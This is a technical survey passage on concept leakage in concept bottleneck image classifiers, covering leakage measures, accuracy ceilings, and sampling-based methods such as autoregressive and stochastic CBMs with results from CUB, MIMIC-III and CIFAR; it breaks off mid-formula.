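# Methods for blocking concept leakage in concept bottleneck models

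## What concept leakage is and what it would mean to block it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. A concept predictor scores the input on a list of properties that people have named in advance, and a label predictor then computes the answer from those scores. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its present form in 2020. Much of the research since then uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which contains photographs of 200 bird species annotated for traits such as a striped belly or a pointed beak. Researchers usually keep 112 of these traits. Given a photograph, a CBM trained on CUB scores traits such as "has black wings" and "has a hooked beak", and then predicts the species.

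The middle layer is there for people to read and correct. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that scores an animal 0.9 for "carnivore", 0.9 for "two-legged" and 0.8 for "claws", and labels it a T-Rex. If a user sees that the animal does not stand on two legs and sets "two-legged" to 0, the label predictor runs again and changes the label to cat. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

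Reading and correcting concept scores both assume that each score reflects only its concept. This assumption fails under concept leakage, when a concept's representation carries information that the concept's true value does not. A score of 0.93 for "has black wings" might reflect only the wings, or it might also reflect that the bird is a crow, and a reader cannot tell which from the score.

### How a score comes to carry more than its concept

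A CBM can pass soft or hard concepts to its label predictor. Soft concepts are probabilities between 0 and 1 or logits (the unbounded numbers a network converts to probabilities), and hard concepts are 0s and 1s. There are three training schemes. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values in the dataset. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor. In joint training, both predictors learn together by minimising $\lambda L_c + L_y$, where $L_c$ is the concept error, $L_y$ is the label error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept error.

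Joint training rewards leakage directly. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, the only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values cannot separate them. But the concept predictor can learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, and the label predictor can then separate the animals by comparing the two scores.

A model can leak the label through its concept scores while adding little to the concept loss. In a made-up example, a cat scores 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, while a dog scores 0.96 for fur and 0.98 for tail. Both animals have fur and a tail, so concept accuracy is perfect. The concept loss is about 0.06 nats per animal (the sum of $-\ln 0.98$ and $-\ln 0.96$), while the label loss can fall from 0.69 nats, the loss of a coin toss, almost to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, that reduction is more than ten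 times the concept loss, and a narrower gap between the scores would make the concept loss smaller still.

An intervention then makes the prediction wrong. When a user correctly confirms that the dog has fur, the fur score rises from 0.96 to 1. It now exceeds the tail score, so the label flips to cat.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace concept leakage to the training objective. It requires each component of the middle layer to be sufficient for its concept, meaning that the concept can be recovered from it. It doesn't require the component to be minimal, meaning that it encodes nothing else. They point out that, in the worst case, a single component could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

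### Sorting digits with two irrelevant concepts

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested whether leakage disappears when the concept predictor is trained without the task labels. The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the CBM had just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test images included no 4s or 5s and had equal numbers of odd and even digits. Every true concept value was therefore 0, so a classifier using the true values could do no better than 50%.

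The concept predictor was trained first, without the odd and even labels. The label predictor was then trained on only the two soft scores and reached 69% accuracy on the test images.

This result arises because a soft score depends on how far an input lies from the concept predictor's boundary between "4" and "not 4". Every training image here is a "not 4", so the predictor can put them all on one side of the boundary, but they still lie at different distances from it, and the score preserves those distances. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the first principal component of the images, the single direction along which the images vary most. The "4" score correlated with it at −0.72 and the "5" score at −0.67, and that component alone was enough to sort odd from even with 86% accuracy. The concept scores therefore carried information about the images beyond whether they showed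 a 4 or a 5.

Concepts don't need any meaning to leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random planes, and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With one random concept, accuracy at classifying digits as odd or even was 59.2% with soft scores and 55.8% with hard ones. With a hundred, it was 92.4% and 78.3%, compared with 99% for a network that received the pixels.

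*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the claim that hard concepts also leak, but less. Whether they do depends on how leakage is defined. If the true binary values already carry the information, a hundred random cuts describe the image well, and nothing has leaked in the sense used here. Hard predictions can still leak through their mistakes. For example, if a predictor wrongly reports black wings mainly on one species, the errors help identify that species.

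Two later versions of the digit test differ from the original in ways that affect the results. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the missing digits as 3 and 4. It replaces the label predictor with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which got 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. In *GlanceNets* (2022), the concept model does train on real 4s and 5s. A classifier then learns to sort the remaining digits into odd and even from the two concept scores, and any accuracy above 50% counts as leakage. This version measures how a concept predictor handles unfamiliar inputs, which is a slightly different question.

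### Measuring the excess

Mutual information gives these examples a common unit. The entropy $H(A)$ is the average uncertainty about a quantity $A$, and the mutual information

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

is the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces it, in bits or nats. For an equal mix of cats and dogs the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The true values of "fur" and "tail" never vary, so they supply 0 bits about it, while the leaky pair of soft scores supplies the full bit.

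Havasi and colleagues treat a set of concepts as complete when $I(y;x \mid c) = 0$, meaning that once you know the true concepts $c$, the input $x$ adds no information about the label $y$. Otherwise the set is incomplete. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition $H(Y \mid C) > 0$ for incompleteness, which is equivalent when the input determines the label.

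*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. Training can therefore lead the model to encode any trace of metastasis in the image in its scores for the listed concepts. A clinician who then corrects the tumour grade also overwrites any evidence of metastasis encoded in that score.

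Parisini and colleagues turn the excess into two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ each reveal about the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big\{I(y;\hat c_i) - I(y;c_i),\ 0\big\}$$

The CTL of a model is the average over its concepts. Interconcept leakage (ICL) does the same for pairs of different concepts, $i \neq j$. It first puts the information that two quantities share on a scale from 0 to 1, by dividing it by the geometric mean of their entropies:

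$$J(A;B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

The score for a pair is the amount by which this ratio is higher for the predicted concepts than for the true ones,

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ J(\hat c_i;\hat c_j) - J(c_i;c_j)\big),$$

and the ICL of a model is the average over all such pairs. If the scores for "black wings" and "black tail" track each other more closely than the two traits do on real birds, ICL is positive. The indices have to differ. A score's information about its own concept can never exceed $H(c_i)$, the whole of what there is to know about that concept, so an inequality with $i$ in both places could not hold. Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points, because soft scores are continuous and nobody has their exact distribution.

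CTL can miss leakage in two ways. It examines one concept at a time, so it can be close to zero even when the label predictor separates cats from dogs perfectly by comparing the fur and tail scores, if each score alone varies too much to reveal the animal. CTL is also a difference, so it is zero for a score that has lost some information about its own concept and gained the same amount about the label from elsewhere. ICL has a narrower defect. It is undefined for a concept that never varies, as in the original digit experiment, because the formula divides by the concept's entropy, which is then zero.

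Makonnen and colleagues avoid the problem with CTL by considering all the concepts together and measuring $I(y;\hat c \mid c)$, the information about the label that remains in the predicted concepts once the true ones are known. Estimating it requires training two extra classifiers, and in their smallest samples the estimate was sometimes negative, which a true mutual information can't be. Almudévar and colleagues require a stricter condition, $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$, which means that, given the true concept, its component $Z_j$ should contain no further information about the input. If brightness had no bearing on the species, a "black wings" score that also varied with the brightness of the photograph would not raise CTL, but it would still fail this condition. The meaning of a claim to have blocked leakage therefore depends on whether it refers to information about the label, the other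 concepts, or anything else in the input.

### The accuracy ceiling

Accuracy gives a cruder test that needs no estimate of mutual information. A classifier that receives the true concepts and nothing else can do no better than to pick the most common label for each combination of concept values, which gives an accuracy of

$$A^*(C) = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y \mid c).$$

If the predicted concepts carry no information about the label beyond what the true concepts carry, so that $I(y;\hat c \mid c) = 0$, they cannot support better predictions of the label than the true concepts can. A CBM that scores above the ceiling $A^*(C)$ must therefore be using information about the label that the true concepts lack. Even an unrestricted network could not exceed this ceiling if the concept set were complete, so exceeding it also shows that the concept set is incomplete.

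CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five classes each. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses the superclasses as the concepts. Knowing the superclass leaves five equally likely classes, so accuracy from the superclass alone is at most 20%, compared with 1% for random choice. The label has an entropy of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, and the superclass supplies $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ of them, so the remaining 2.32 bits have to come from elsewhere. If a model built on these 20 concepts names the right class half the time, at least 30 percentage points of its accuracy come from information that the concepts don't contain.

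Mahinpei and colleagues give a smaller example. The label is "yes" when at least two of three independent, evenly balanced binary concepts are true, but the model has only two of the three. Those two agree half the time, which determines the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the third concept and the model can only guess, so its maximum accuracy is 75%. (They mention a maximum of about 83%, which is a mistake; a network they trained on the true values of the two concepts got 75%.) Their jointly trained soft CBM scored above 90%.

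The digit test works the same way when no digits are missing. With two digits as concepts, a classifier can be right on those two but has only a 50% chance on each of the other eight, so its accuracy should be about 20% + 40% = 60%. Lockhart and colleagues measured 59.6% with hard concepts and 64.2% with soft ones.

On real data the ceiling is harder to find because the true distribution $P(y \mid c)$ is unknown. Researchers can estimate it by training a label predictor on the true concepts and measuring its accuracy, but if that predictor is weak, the estimate is too low and models that don't leak appear to leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more careful comparison. It ranks the concepts by their true correlation with the label and starts with the least correlated, which should be nearly useless for predicting it. One linear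 classifier then predicts the label from the true concept values and another from the predicted values. The gap between their F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) is the measure of leakage. This treats the true and predicted values alike, although a linear classifier may miss combinations of true concepts that a stronger one would use.

A soft CBM often beats a hard one, but this doesn't prove leakage. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.55 on one photograph and 0.99 on another. A hard model rounds both to 1 and loses the information that the first was uncertain. A soft model keeps it and can rely more on the other concepts when the wings are unclear. This is legitimate evidence about the wings, and if the concept set is complete, the soft model can use it to beat the hard one without exceeding the ceiling.

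Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset, OverlappingBlobs, in which the concept is impossible to determine from the input for one of the two labels and easy to determine for the other. Label accuracy was 51.9% with hard concepts (0 or 1). They then ran the concept predictor many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), rounded each result to 0 or 1, and passed the average to the label predictor. Accuracy rose to 95.2% because an unclear concept is a strong clue to the label. On a companion dataset where the concept is easy to read and unrelated to the label, the same procedure gave 49.7% accuracy, while ordinary soft scores gave 85.6%.

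They count the 95.2% as a proper use of uncertainty. But it looks like leakage under the definition $I(y;\hat c \mid c) > 0$, since the true concept value alone seems to reveal almost nothing about the label there. Which description is right can't be determined from the formulas, because it depends on whether a user would accept "the wings were hard to make out" as a reason for naming a species.

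### Removed, relocated or refused

After researchers modify a CBM, the evidence of leakage may disappear. For example, CTL may fall to zero, or accuracy on the digit test may return to 50%. This can happen for several different reasons.

The modification may have removed the excess information, so that it no longer reaches the label predictor by any path. With an incomplete concept set, this must lower accuracy. A model with the CIFAR-100 superclasses as its concepts and no leakage can score at most 20%. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues from this that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal, because incomplete concept sets are normal when concept labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance.

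The information may instead have moved to a side channel, an extra path that many designs add to carry unnamed information from the input to the label predictor. The named scores can then be free of leakage while the label depends on information that no user can read. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a path as a form of leakage. Adding a side channel also doesn't guarantee that the named scores are free of leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their two-concept model a free third unit for the missing concept, that unit matched the missing concept in only some runs. The two named units still predicted concepts other than their own, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.69 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

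CTL and ICL cannot detect relocated leakage because their formulas use only the named concept scores. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based CBM, which scores how well a label fits the concepts and the input, gets near-zero values on both measures because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

The remaining option is for a model to return no prediction on inputs where leakage would show, as *GlanceNets* does with inputs unlike its training data. In the digit test, a model that trained on 4s and 5s and rejects everything else gives a classifier nothing to exploit. Refusing may well be right, since a missing answer can't mislead anyone, but the concept scores for the rejected images may contain as much excess information as before. The result also has no bearing on leakage in the images that the model accepts.

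Telling these cases apart takes more than one measurement. Accuracy above the ceiling distinguishes relocation from removal, but only if the ceiling is known. Refusal is visible only if researchers report what share of inputs the model rejected and how much leakage remains in the others. Parisini and colleagues point out that in an ordinary CBM, a drop in accuracy after users intervene to correct the concepts is a sure sign of leakage, but a rise doesn't show that leakage is absent.

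For every method that claims to block leakage, we therefore need to know whether the excess information left the model, moved to another path, or stayed where it was while the model returned no answer on the inputs that would reveal it. We also need to know whether the reported experiment would have given a different result in each case.

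## Sampling binary concepts: autoregressive and stochastic models

Rounding concept probabilities to 0 or 1 is the most direct way to stop a label predictor from exploiting the difference between 0.98 and 0.96, but it also discards the concept predictor's legitimate uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues proposed preserving that uncertainty by using the probabilities only to sample 0s and 1s.

### Averaging over binary draws

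In their hard CBM, the model draws a 0 or a 1 for every concept according to its probability and passes the resulting list to the label predictor, which returns a probability for each label. The model repeats this $M$ times and averages the answers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p\big(y \mid c^{(m)}\big)$$

The exact average would run over every combination of concept values. CUB's 112 concepts have $2^{112}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$, so Havasi and colleagues average over 200 samples instead. A concept with a probability of 0.55 is 1 in about 110 samples and 0 in the rest, so the final prediction reflects the uncertainty even though the label predictor receives only 0s and 1s.

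Training the concept and label predictors independently on the true concepts also helps prevent leakage. The label predictor never receives the concept predictor's outputs during training, so it can't learn to decode information hidden in them. Havasi and colleagues credit the binary inputs with preventing leakage and say less about independent training. Later models kept the binary inputs but dropped independent training.

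Hard CBMs usually predict labels less accurately than soft ones, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. First, the concept set may be incomplete, which they address with a side channel. Second, even when the set is complete, an ordinary concept predictor scores each concept separately, so its samples don't reflect correlations between concepts.

### Predicting each concept from the ones before it

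Suppose a photograph is too blurred to tell fur from scales, and the concept predictor gives each a probability of 0.5. If a hard CBM samples the two concepts independently, a quarter of the samples have both and another quarter have neither, so half describe animals that don't exist. In a soft CBM, the label predictor receives the probabilities themselves and can learn how to interpret a pair of 0.5s.

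The autoregressive predictor avoids this by putting the concepts in a fixed order and predicting each one from the image and all the concepts before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p\big(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}\big)$$

If the draw for "fur" is 1, the probability of "scales" falls close to 0, and if it is 0, the probability of "scales" rises close to 1, so every draw describes a possible animal. On CUB, a pre-trained image network (Inception v3) supplies the image features, and each concept has its own small two-layer network that takes those features and the earlier concepts as input. During training, these networks receive the true values of the earlier concepts, so the loss is a sum of 112 yes-or-no prediction losses. At test time, the model has to draw the concepts one at a time.

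Interventions are awkward in such a chain. If a user corrects the fiftieth concept, the later concepts can adjust because they take it as an input, but the model has already sampled the first 49. Havasi and colleagues solve this with importance weighting.

1. Start a pass through the concepts with a weight of 1.
2. At a concept that the user has not corrected, draw a value as usual.
3. At a corrected concept, insert the user's value, and multiply the weight by the probability that the model gave to this value after the concepts drawn so far.
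4. After $M$ passes, average the label predictions in proportion to their weights.

In symbols, with $I$ for the set of corrected concepts and $\hat c_k$ for the user's value of concept $k$,

$$p\big(y \mid x, \{\hat c_i\}_{i \in I}\big) \approx \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p(y \mid c^{(m)})}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \prod_{k \in I} p\big(\hat c_k \mid x, c^{(m)}_1, \dots, c^{(m)}_{k-1}\big).$$

In a made-up example, a model samples "fur" first, with probability 0.7. The probability of "scales" is then 0.02 if the animal has fur and 0.9 if it doesn't. A user confirms that the animal has scales, so each pass is weighted by the probability it gave to scales. Of 200 passes, about 140 include fur and have a weight of 0.02 each, or 2.8 in total. The other 60 have a weight of 0.9 each, or 54 in total. Fur now has about 5% of the weight, down from 70%, so correcting a later concept has revised an earlier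 one.

This weighting adds noise, because a few passes end up with almost all the weight if the user's value had a low probability in nearly every pass. To test whether the order of concepts matters, Havasi and colleagues trained a second model on the reversed order. Interventions also worked in that model, though the two orders differed slightly on CUB after about ten groups of concepts had been corrected. Raising the number of draws from 200 to 1,000 did not close the gap, and they suspect that one order is easier to learn.

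### Results on hospital records and birds

Havasi and colleagues tested the models on two datasets. The first is 796,250 time steps from the hospital records of 17,289 patients in MIMIC-III. The task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The 22 concepts are synthetic. For example, a patient's temperature sets the probability of "severe fever" along a smooth curve, so the inputs don't fully determine the concepts. The second dataset is CUB with the usual 112 concepts. Concept accuracy in their results is the share of inputs for which the model gets every concept right, which is much stricter than the average accuracy per concept.

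| Model | MIMIC-III, all concepts right (%) | MIMIC-III, label right (%) | CUB, all concepts right (%) | CUB, label right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
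| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

On MIMIC-III, the autoregressive model performs best on both measures. On CUB, it gets all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of the photographs, compared with 68.0% for the plain hard model and 47.9% for the soft joint model with $\lambda = 0.1$. Its label accuracy on CUB is one percentage point lower than that soft model's.

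It is less clear how much of this concerns leakage. In both datasets the true concepts determine the label, so no model can reveal leakage by exceeding the accuracy ceiling, which is 100%, and the conditional measure $I(y;\hat c \mid c)$ is zero for every model. Havasi and colleagues therefore rely on indirect signs. For example, soft models often get the label right while getting some concept wrong, which they consider possible only through leakage. But the plain hard model does this too (68.0% against 79.5%), and a classifier can often recognise a species with one of 112 traits wrong. The result for $\lambda = 0.01$ is far more persuasive, because that model almost never gets all the concepts right and still names the species correctly 82.1% of the time.

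The 20-point gap in concept accuracy between the soft models and the plain hard model on CUB probably has little to do with leakage. The soft independent model and the hard model train their concept predictors on the same objective, without the task labels, and both score 38.7% on MIMIC-III. On CUB, Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and the soft models for 60, following the settings of the original CBM work. The longer training most likely explains the increase from 48.1% to 68.0%. The further increase to 81.4% is better evidence for the autoregressive design, though that model trained for 200 epochs.

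The 81.4% needs another caveat because researchers prepare CUB by replacing the annotations of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a raven gets the same 112 values. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognises the species can then get every concept right by looking up that species' values, without detecting the individual concepts in the photograph. An autoregressive predictor seems well placed to do this, since once it has sampled enough concepts to identify a species, the rest follow. Its concept accuracy and label accuracy on CUB are almost equal (81.4% and 81.7%), as one would expect if it usually got either both the species and all of its concepts right or neither.

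Saralajew and colleagues also compared the majority-vote values with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The best classifier they trained on the original annotations reached 37.5% species accuracy. They treat that figure as a reference, not a strict limit, because each photograph had a single annotator and the annotations are noisy. Still, a binary vector that supports 80% accuracy must contain much information about the species that the annotators did not record in the photograph. Hard concepts on CUB therefore leak heavily if "true concept" means what is visible in the image, but by the conditional measure they can't leak at all if it means the species' standard values.

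The strongest evidence in the study comes from interventions, in which Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones. The label accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell quickly, and they still mislabelled inputs when every concept was correct. These were the only models whose label predictors learned from predicted concepts. The soft independent model and both hard models improved with each correction, and the autoregressive hard model did best on both datasets.

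The autoregressive model is also slower. One epoch on MIMIC-III took 173 seconds, against 27 for the plain hard model. On CUB, where the image network accounts for most of the computation, it took 83 seconds against 51.

### A joint distribution over the concepts

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the chain with one distribution over all the concepts together. For each image $x$, a network outputs a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix, which records how the logits vary together:

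$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big)$$

With 112 concepts, the matrix covers 6,216 pairs. To make a prediction, the model draws a full set of logits from this Gaussian, converts each to a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and draws a 0 or 1 from each probability. The label predictor receives these binary values, and the model averages its answers over 100 such draws. The draws are independent, so the model can make them all at once. In the authors' timing on CUB, the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as a Stochastic CBM to process the test set.

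The training loss has three parts:

$$-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \exp\Big(-\sum_i \mathrm{BCE}\big(c_i, \sigma(\eta_i^{(m)})\big)\Big) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}\Big(y, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} g(c^{(m)})\Big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i \neq j}\big|\Sigma(x)^{-1}_{ij}\big|$$

The first part measures how well the sampled logits explain the true concepts. BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and the exponential inside the average makes the loss lower when the model gets combinations of concepts right. The second part is the classification loss (CE) of the label predictor $g$, computed on its averaged prediction. The third penalises links between concepts that aren't needed to fit the data.

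The second part trains the two halves jointly. This is difficult because a small change in a probability usually leaves the sampled 0 or 1 unchanged, so the label loss provides no gradient for training the concept predictor. Vandenhirtz and colleagues use the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax trick, which keeps the binary value in the forward pass but computes gradients through a smooth approximation. This lets the label loss adjust the concept probabilities. An autoregressive model could in principle be trained this way too, but sampling the concepts one by one at every training step would take too long.

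**How a correction spreads.** If a user corrects a set $S$ of concepts, the Gaussian gives the effect on the remaining ones in closed form. With $\eta'_S$ for the new logits of the corrected concepts, the mean of the others becomes

$$\bar\mu = \mu_{\setminus S} + \Sigma_{\setminus S, S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S),$$

and their variance shrinks. The authors' example is a yellow warbler. If a user confirms that its main colour is yellow, a yellow crown becomes more likely as well.

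The user supplies only a 1, so the model has to choose the new logit. The original CBM work uses the 95th percentile of the training scores for a 1 and the 5th for a 0. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that if the model's logit for "yellow" was already above the 95th percentile, confirming the concept would lower it, and the formula would then lower the crown's logit too. They instead pick the logits that make the user's values most probable, moving them only in the direction of the correction and keeping them within a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction. For example, suppose both logits have mean −1 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6. For a single corrected concept, the region allows a shift of 2.58 standard deviations, so the logit for "main colour yellow" moves from −1 to 1.58. The mean logit for "yellow crown" rises by 0.6 × 2.58, to 0.55, and the corresponding probability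 rises from 27% to 63%. The label predictor receives a 1 for the corrected concept and newly sampled values for the others.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested two versions, each with ten random seeds. The amortised version computes a covariance matrix for each image, and the global version learns one matrix for the whole dataset. Their synthetic dataset has 50,000 points and 100 concepts with built-in correlations. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has no concept annotations. They therefore took 143 concepts that the language model GPT-3 had proposed and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to mark each one as present or absent in each image. Their comparison includes concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

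| Model | Synthetic, label right (%) | CUB, label right (%) | CIFAR-10, label right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, joint | 58.4 | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| CEM | 58.0 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Autoregressive CBM, independent | 59.6 | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 58.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortised | 59.0 | 69.9 | 71.7 |

Before interventions, the five methods perform similarly, with an average accuracy per concept of about 95% on CUB. Label accuracy on CUB is about 12 points lower than in Havasi and colleagues' work, which used a different image network. Once users start correcting concepts, the stochastic models improve faster than the others in both concept and label accuracy, especially over the first few corrections. Their concept probabilities on CUB also match observed frequencies more closely, with an expected calibration error of 1.85% for the amortised version against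 2.44% for the hard CBM.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues adopt binary concepts "to prevent leakage" but do not measure leakage. They evaluate accuracy, calibration and the response to interventions. They raise the possibility of leakage only for the CEM, which has the worst concept accuracy and the best label accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three of the four authors later co-wrote the paper by Makonnen and colleagues that proposes $I(y;\hat c \mid c)$ as a leakage measure, but its experiments cover synthetic data and soft joint CBMs.

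Some of the results are consistent with a small leak. Vandenhirtz and colleagues say that the CIFAR-10 concepts are not enough to determine the class. On that dataset, the amortised model beats the autoregressive one by 2.8 points. The amortised model's label predictor learned from predicted concepts, while the autoregressive model's learned from true concepts. Part of the gap may come from better concept predictions (86.0% against 85.3%). Joint training also lets the label predictor adjust for the concept predictor's typical mistakes, which isn't leakage. When users correct nearly all the concepts, the autoregressive model matches or beats the stochastic ones, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute to its independent training.

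### Dropout votes and probabilistic embeddings

The Monte Carlo dropout method of Lockhart and colleagues runs the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off. It differs in averaging the 0-or-1 predictions from these runs before they reach the label predictor, which therefore again receives a number between 0 and 1.

They claim that this removes the leaked information while preserving uncertainty. The results support the claim on data where the concepts are easy to read. On the digit test with missing digits, averaged votes gave 50.2% accuracy, which is chance, while the same dropout runs without rounding gave 64.9%. On a synthetic version of that test, where the concept is absent from every data point, accuracy was 48.7% with rounding and 97.9% without. So the rounding blocks the leakage, and dropout alone does not. A point far from the concept boundary gets the same vote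 from nearly every run, so its average is almost exactly 0 or 1, whatever its distance.

That protection weakens close to the boundary, where the runs disagree. If 70% of runs predict "fur" for a typical cat and 60% for a typical dog, the average is a graded score like any other, and a label predictor trained on these averages can use the difference. On AmbiguousBlobs, a synthetic dataset where the concept is slightly unclear for one of the two labels, accuracy rose from 48.6% with plain hard concepts to 59.5% with averaged predictions. Lockhart and colleagues intended that gain, since they built the dataset so that uncertainty about the concept would help predict the label. But the method doesn't separate such uncertainty from an accidental difference between cats and dogs. They also tested it only on two-dimensional toy data and handwritten digits, with small networks.

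Probabilistic CBMs are grouped with these methods because they also sample, but Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) do not claim that they stop leakage. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* mentions leakage as a problem others have worked on and addresses ambiguity instead. For example, a photograph may hide a bird's tail, but an ordinary CBM must still give the tail concepts a definite score.

Their model represents each concept by a cloud of points, a Gaussian with its own mean and spread in a space of several dimensions. Each concept also has two learned anchor points in this space, $z^+$ for "present" and $z^-$ for "absent". For a point $z$ from the cloud, the probability that the concept is present depends on which anchor is closer:

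$$p(c = 1 \mid z) = \sigma\big(a\,(\lVert z - z^- \rVert - \lVert z - z^+ \rVert)\big)$$

Here $a$ is a learned positive number. The model averages this expression over many sampled points and measures uncertainty by the size of the cloud. To predict the class, it joins the sampled points of all the concepts, projects them into another space and compares the result with an anchor for each class.

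The class predictor receives the points themselves, so information can leak. The concept's probability fixes only the difference between two distances, and many positions in the space share that difference, so a point's position can also encode other information about the image. Training includes two measures meant to reduce this leakage. First, a KL divergence penalty pulls each cloud towards a standard Gaussian, which Kim and colleagues expect to leave only information that matters for the concept. Second, they train the two halves of the model one after the other, and while the class predictor trains, they randomly replace some of the sampled points with the anchor for the true concept value. The class predictor still learns partly from predicted points. Later researchers have computed leakage scores for the model, which belong in the comparison of methods.

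Reports differ on how reliable the uncertainty estimates are. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) summarises the original tests on CUB and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, as showing that uncertainty rises when something hides the relevant part of the image and that it helps users choose which concepts to correct. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that, on randomly chosen test images, the model often reports low uncertainty for concepts that are visibly unclear, though it cautions that such examples are limited in scope.

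### How averaging can restore the leak

The hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues samples binary concepts and trains its label predictor on true concepts. Stochastic CBMs also sample binary concepts, but they don't train the label predictor on true ones. The constructed example below shows what can happen with binary sampling alone.

As before, cats and dogs are equally common and always have fur and a tail, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. Suppose the concept predictor gives cats probabilities of 0.9 for fur and 0.8 for tail, and gives dogs 0.8 for fur and 0.9 for tail. A label predictor trained on binary samples gives "cat" a score of 0.9 when it receives fur without a tail, 0.1 when it receives a tail without fur, and 0.5 otherwise.

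| Draw (fur, tail) | Chance for a cat | Chance for a dog | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Average score for "cat" | 0.54 | 0.46 | |

A single draw carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the label. For a cat, it favors the correct label 18% of the time and the wrong label 8% of the time. In the remaining 74% the model has to guess at random, so it is right 55% of the time overall. With 200 draws, a cat produces about 36 cases of fur without a tail and 16 of a tail without fur. The difference of 20 is 2.8 times its standard deviation of about 7, so the averaged score falls on the correct side of 0.5 about 99.8% of the time. Together, the 200 draws carry almost the full bit.

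No individual input to the label predictor ever contained anything but 0s and 1s. The leak comes from the averaging. When the model draws concepts independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the average over endless draws is

$$\bar f(p) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^K} f(c) \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{c_i}(1 - p_i)^{1 - c_i},$$

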